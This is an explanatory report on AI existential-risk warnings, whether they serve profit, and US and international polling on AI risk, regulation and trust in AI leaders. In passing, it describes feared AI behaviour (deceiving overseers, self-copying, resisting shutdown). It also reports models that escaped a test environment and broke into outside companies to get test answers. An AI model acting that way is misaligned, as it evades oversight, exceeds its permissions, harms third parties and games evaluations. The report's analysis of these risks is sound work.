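# Public opinion on AI risk, and the charge that warnings about AI are made for profit

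## Who warns about AI, who objects, and how the dispute grew

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster on humanity date from the first years of electronic computing. For decades they came from a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. Since 2023 they have also come from the heads and staff of the companies that build AI, which has started a further dispute about the people giving the warnings. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that government should regulate it, but most also distrust the company leaders who issue some of the loudest warnings. Critics charge that the warnings sell products, shut out competitors, pay advocates' salaries, distract from current harms or repeat old panics about new machines. Defenders reply that the warnings are sincere.

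### What the warners fear

The dispute centres on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes several routes to it. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure, or an AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains two problems that researchers at the companies particularly worry about happening together. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more power. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design their own successors, and do it faster than people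 could. If a misaligned system builds the next one too fast for anyone to check, people may get no later chance to correct the mistake.

Estimates of these risks are personal judgements, and they do not all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how unreliable such figures are. The typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10% when the question specified loss of control over AI as the cause, even though the narrower question should have received the lower estimate.

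### Who is on each side

The most prominent people warning about AI are Amodei at Anthropic, Sam Altman at OpenAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. They lead frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Employees of these companies should be considered separately, because some of them accuse their own employers. Hinton is the best known of the academics. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organise open letters. In this report, a safety advocate is anyone, inside or outside a company, who publicly urges limits on AI because of severe risks.

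The objectors fall into two camps. Some stress the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost work and pollution. They complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, and they generally want tighter rules for AI companies. Others, investors and officials who oppose regulation, want looser rules and suspect the people issuing warnings of seeking laws that would benefit themselves.

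### From Turing to the letters of 2023

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in the 1950s that machines might eventually dominate, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI was founded the following year, and a group of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. In testimony to the Canadian Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called it "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns go back decades. He also allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The dates support his point that the fear did not start as a way to sell AI products, but they don't show how companies use it now.

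In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, covered both present and future harms. It included questions about whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, and develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. The companies carried on training. Amodei (2026) later defended that choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

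Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks. In the same month the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. This has fed suspicion ever since, because company leaders signed a statement that committed them to nothing after ignoring the earlier letter's request for a six-month pause.

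Warnings continued in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left the same month. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

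### "Pacing the Frontier"

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three disclosures that changed the context of the dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it became the first frontier AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test they were taking.

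A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anybody to slow down.

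Only a small share of lab employees signed the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a tally that compares signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and some of those who did not sign may not have seen the letter in time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so signing it took less courage than resigning.

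Some safety advocates thought the wording feeble. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards the danger as far greater than most company staff do, said the signatories were "softpedaling". He argued that a bridge would close at once if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get the signatures, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. That is a fair political defence, but the vagueness also means readers can learn little from the letter about how likely its signatories think extinction is.

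### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 4, 2026, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to slow down together, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). The statement drew far less attention than Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, did on Tuesday, September 8, when he announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

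Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026) says he came across Bostrom's book at school. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as careful.

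The passage most relevant to the charge of profit appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), where Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and confess their fear in private. If he is right, company leaders have been playing the danger down rather than exaggerating it for profit.

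Coxon had also given up his Anthropic equity. Employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he told Axios, for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he held equity in OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

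Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Others saw the warnings as a sales pitch or a blunder, coming weeks before an expected public share sale that could value Anthropic at about $2 trillion.

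Coxon's post had 142 million views within about two days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Leike's post in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Views on X count how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw each post, but the gap is still enormous and the message was much the same. The developer who blogs as paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's message. Lichtenberg attributes it to timing, because by September most Americans already opposed new data centres, and an audience angry at the industry was receptive to dire warnings about it. Publicity work also played some part. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who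 writes *Interconnects*, suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, and considers this normal practice, since nobody involved foresaw how far it would spread.

Politicians responded within a day or two. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic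 power with Anthropic", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

President Trump sided with the objectors. He conceded that AI needs some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Days later he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). Some Republicans in Congress told Raw Story that the warnings were a money grab (*'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings*, 2026). In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale (Stan, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, 2026).

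### Sincerity, profit and truth

Much of this dispute confuses three questions: whether the people who warn about AI are sincere, whether they profit, and whether their warnings are true. Lawmakers who call the warnings a money grab treat a point about profit as if it settled their truth. Sanders reasoned in the opposite direction when he argued that the builders of AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Their admission shows what they believe, but they could be wrong.

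Whether people who warn about AI are sincere, whether they stand to profit, and whether they are right are separate questions. Lambert thinks Coxon is acting "genuinely and with good intentions", but also thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing. People can also have both financial and sincere motives. Marks says developers carry on despite the danger they see because of commercial incentives and the fear that less responsible rivals would get there first. A warning may also be correct even if the person giving it stands to profit, just as a roofer who wants the job may be right that a roof is about to leak.

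Each question needs different evidence. What people say in private and what they give up help show whether they are sincere, while shareholdings, salaries and sales help show whether they profit. Whether the warning is true depends on the machines and on whether people can keep control of them. Coxon's best-supported claim is that people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm this, and they did. Their view on whether AI will kill everyone is expert opinion about something that has never happened, and the shares Coxon lost are not further evidence for it.

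## What Americans tell pollsters about AI risk and regulation

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, came out on September 30, three weeks after Coxon resigned. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development.

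The reliability of these polls depends partly on how the pollster finds people. The Pew Research Center and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, use probability samples, drawing people at random from the population. YouGov, which also polls for CBS News and *The Economist*, uses an opt-in panel of people who signed themselves up, and weights their answers to match the country's mix of age, sex, race and education. Volunteers may still differ from other people in ways that weighting can't fix, and those who fill in online surveys for fun or money are probably more comfortable with computers than most. On AI, though, the two methods have given very similar results. The margin of error in most of these polls is about three percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance.

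### Whether AI is moving too fast

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the rest of the answers. Other pollsters found almost the same share earlier in the year. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February, seven months before Coxon's resignation, and found 63% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). YouGov found 65% around the start of June (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in July.

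| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| *Economist*/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| *Economist*/YouGov | July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want anything done about it, so Quinnipiac asked adults which of four statements came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Less than a quarter chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Thirty percent is a large share for a position that almost no company leader holds, though the condition is vague. Evaluating a system's safety could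 take a few weeks of testing, or decades if the standard is proof that a superintelligence will obey.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably explains much of the spread. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a mid-September poll thought AI was moving too fast.

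As early as July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 people in a YouGov survey reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) preferred to slow AI development down, while 8% preferred to speed it up. This preference also seems to hold when people are reminded of competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach.

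### Whether AI could threaten humanity

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. A person who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned about it, so the poll doesn't show that 73% of Americans share Hinton's or Hubinger's estimate of the odds.

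The 52% who worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents could be thinking of scams and surveillance, or of AI-designed biological weapons. Existential risk includes misuse of the second kind, so their answer is not a rejection of the gravest warnings. It does show that the danger that most troubles researchers at the companies, a misaligned system that escapes control, comes second for the public. Still, CBS News found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

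Pollsters often mix extinction with more ordinary dangers. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44%, but that item covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about scams could have chosen it. Effects on the economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn, each got 35%. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but "human control" might mean preventing a takeover or just having a doctor check a diagnosis.

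In 2023, most Americans polled already saw AI as a threat to humanity. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 61% took that view. A week later, Quinnipiac found that 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Both polls came out in May 2023, two months after the letter calling for a pause and shortly before the one-sentence statement on extinction. In a July 2023 poll that Axios published, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% of all respondents believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

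These results can't establish a precise trend, because the polls worded their questions differently ("will threaten", "could eventually threaten" and "concerned that it could threaten"). But the results give no reason to think that fear for humanity's survival is far more common now than three years ago.

### Jobs and everyday life

Job loss is among the effects Americans most often expect from AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, reports that 79% think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of its AI survey, put the figure at seven in ten. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults with YouGov on May 13–15 and found that 65% expected fewer jobs, 18% more jobs and 17% no effect.

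Americans worry less about their own jobs than about other people's. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 citizens and found that 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. In May 2023, only 24% of workers in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that AI could replace their jobs, The Hill reported. The Annenberg question also covered reduced hours, so the wording may account for some of the 17-point increase, but probably not all of it.

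People who worry about losing jobs to AI often worry about human survival too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was AI taking jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Then he brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots turn on humanity.

Americans' answers on whether AI is good or bad overall depend heavily on whether the poll offers a middle answer. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years and 16% a positive one. The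 split was closer when people were asked about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

Gallup is the best guide to change over the whole period because it has asked several of its questions since 2023. That year, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. This fell to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans as a whole are therefore about as negative about AI as they were in 2023, even though far more of them now use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording slightly between the two surveys.

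### Whether government should regulate AI

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. That is easy to agree with, because "guardrails" can mean whatever the listener likes. The question on independent safety standards is a better test because it included a drawback, slower development. Support fell only to 86%, with 9% opposed.

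Other pollsters have found the same lean when they asked about different trade-offs. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters conducted May 15–18. Of those voters, 40% said addressing AI regulation was extremely urgent, and another 37% said it was very urgent. When asked about the aim of regulation, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

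Navigator asked whether people wanted more or less AI regulation than exists now. In October, 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The 66% is well below Quinnipiac's 86%, but it is probably more useful to a politician wondering how many voters want new laws, since someone can approve of safety standards in principle without thinking the present rules are too weak. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also asked about present policy, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

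Advocacy groups get still higher numbers, and their methods deserve more suspicion. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Smaller majorities, still above 80%, wanted Congress to make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI, and wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human systems until they can show they can control them. The institute campaigns for such measures, and its poll asked people to agree or disagree with statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads them, and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. But Quinnipiac got the same 86% with a drawback included, so it is hard to dismiss the whole majority as a product of friendly wording.

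Americans are divided, however, over working with other countries on AI, which the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for. In the Fox News poll of May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

### Who should do the regulating

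Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and most doubt that it can. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar 63% among registered voters polled in early 2026, hardly changed since 2023. In CBS News' May poll (2026), two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure people use AI appropriately.

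Neither party has gained much from the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Only 31% approve of President Trump's handling of AI.

Americans are more likely to trust the government to regulate AI when their own party holds the White House. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked confidence, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Many answers to questions about regulating AI therefore probably reflect people's opinions about who is president.

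Americans tend to prefer independent experts to oversee AI. Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. AI companies and an international body each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems. When asked who should write the rules, 54% named the US government and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% favored letting each company write its own.

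This preference explains an odd result in the Fox News poll, where slightly more voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation (54%) than gave it to the federal government (51%). People can think companies should deal with the problems they cause and still want someone else to check that they have.

### Differences by party, age, sex and use

Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI, but the gap depends on the question. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. The shares were 68% and 56% in YouGov's July poll, and 71% and 66% in its poll from around the start of June. The parties differ more over how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18–21 poll, finds that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and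 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

Some of this division is recent. In 2023, three in four members of each party thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. In 2024, Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in their confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 the share lacking confidence had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. Even so, Navigator found that 61% of Republicans want more regulation, compared with 56% of independents and 74% of Democrats.

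Young adults have become the most pessimistic about what AI will do, but younger voters are less eager than older ones to regulate it. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 30% in 2023. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to affect society negatively, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. In a May Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 thought regulation was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Two-thirds of the younger group put protecting the public before innovation, compared with nearly nine in ten of the older group. Perhaps younger people expect less from government or think it's too late, but none of these surveys can confirm either explanation.

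Polls conflict on which age group is more worried about the pace of AI and its effect on jobs. AP-NORC found more concern about pace among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, but Fox News found in early 2026 that voters 65 and over were more likely to think AI was moving too fast. In March Quinnipiac reported that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, but in May CBS News found that 57% of people under 30 expected job losses, the lowest share of any age group. Subgroups are small and have much larger margins of error than the full samples, so any single claim about the young should carry less weight than the headline figures. Younger people do seem to take extinction from any cause more seriously. Soon after the 2023 letter, YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those 65 and over.

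Women are more anxious about AI than men. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful and 21% were the reverse, while men split almost evenly, at 34% and 35%. The gap was wider among parents, with 46% of mothers and 29% of fathers mainly anxious. Different expectations about jobs don't seem to be the reason, since 65% of both men and women in the May CBS News poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

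People who use AI often like it more. In Navigator's survey, 40% of frequent users were mainly hopeful and 26% mainly anxious, while among people who rarely or never use it, 11% were mainly hopeful and 58% mainly anxious. People who like a technology use it more in the first place, so the gap may not mean that using AI reduces fear of it. Adults under 30 are heavy users and have the most pessimistic expectations. Support for more regulation is 62% among frequent users, almost the same as in the whole population, and 57% among those who told Navigator that they love AI.

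### Trust in AI company leaders and beliefs about their motives

Americans distrust the people who run AI companies about as much as they worry about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Companies do a little better when the question is broader. Pew found that 59% of adults lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup found that 27% have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question also covers banks and shops that only use AI, so it measures something different from trust in Altman or Amodei.

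Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but share the fear that some of those leaders express. Quinnipiac asked the same sample about both, and 73% and 74% add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must be both concerned about human survival and distrustful of AI company leaders. The overlap could be much larger. These people may have believed the warnings despite the source, or they may have got the fear elsewhere, such as from films like *Terminator*.

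The most direct evidence on motives is a CBS News poll from May 2026, which asked people to say yes or no to whether AI companies and developers are "trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. For giving themselves more power, 78% said yes, as did 78% for replacing human workers, 71% for making scientific and medical advances, and 68% for making tasks easier for people. Because the shares for power and scientific progress add up to 149%, at least 49% of adults think the companies want both. Most Americans therefore see some good motives in the companies, though they are readier to believe the selfish ones. Suspicion of a power motive crosses party lines, with 83% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 75% of Republicans answering yes.

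The 78% figure doesn't prove that the public considers the warnings self-serving, because the question was about why companies promote the use of AI, and telling people that a product might kill them is an unusual way to promote it. Someone who thinks Anthropic wants power could take Amodei's warnings either as a boast about how powerful its product is or as an admission that the company would rather not have made.

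No pollster appears to have asked Americans directly whether they think warnings about AI are sincere or a form of marketing. On November 13, 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked about the leaders' general character, which addresses the issue no more directly than Quinnipiac's question did. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) came closer in May. It quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and asked people to describe in their own words how this made them feel about AI. In 48% of the answers, people expressed fear or expected harm. That suggests many people took the forecast at face value, but the poll asked for their reaction to the forecast, not their opinion of the man who made it.

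A proper survey on sincerity would also have to ask about different speakers separately. The leaders whom 74% of Americans distrust include Amodei and Altman, but not Hinton or Coxon, who had both quit their companies. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts more than twice as often as AI companies to regulate AI, and they might well draw the same distinction if asked who is telling the truth.

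## How attitudes to AI differ between countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Only Italy had as high a share, while South Korea's was 16%.

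| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Have heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 30% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
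| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

In all 25 countries, at most three in ten people were mainly excited about AI, so low worry in Japan or South Korea mostly reflects mixed feelings rather than enthusiasm. A year later, the share of Americans who were mainly worried had hardly changed, at 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

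Newer surveys cover more countries. On September 17, 2026, Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported Pew's results from 37 countries. Five days later, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism outweighed concern in Gallup's survey, also of 37 countries. More adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of Gallup's countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The Pew and Gallup findings are compatible, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

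The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. In its 2025 survey of 30 countries, 52% said products and services that use AI excited them and 53% said they made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 survey, 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with a 32-country average of 50%, and only 29% were excited.

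These questions are about AI in general, so they don't measure fear of extinction. A poll by the research company Public First comes closer to doing so. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists lost jobs, misuse and loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common worries that people in different countries named. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The fear that Coxon and Hubinger expressed is evidently familiar outside the United States, though the poll can't show whether it came from the companies' warnings.

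### What people in seven countries want from regulation

People in less worried countries want regulation too. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults across seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was highest in China, at 5.59, followed by the United Kingdom (5.54), the United States (5.40), Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28) and South Africa (5.07). India had the lowest average, at 4.77, still above the midpoint of 4.

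Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented options whose features vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

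The largest gap was between safety and innovation. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it narrowly missed statistical significance.

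Countries disagreed more about who should regulate AI. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government to firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in five of the countries favoured international rules. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were split, as they were in the Fox News poll in May.

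Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the US government's approach, which emphasises innovation, self-regulation and national freedom of action, is badly out of step with what citizens, including Americans, want. This is fair on safety, but less well supported on national freedom of action, because the American public was indifferent between national and international rules. The experiment also never mentioned extinction or superintelligence. It shows that people like safety as a goal, but not whether they would accept the limits on AI development that safety advocates propose.

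People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, had the strongest preference for safety. Respondents' views on income equality and public ownership, which the researchers used to place them on the left or right, made little difference. But people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety than people with none of the three.

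### Wealth, growth and experience of AI

Several surveys find that people in rich countries worry more about AI. Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. The Public First poll found that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic and were acutely concerned about white-collar and entry-level jobs. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

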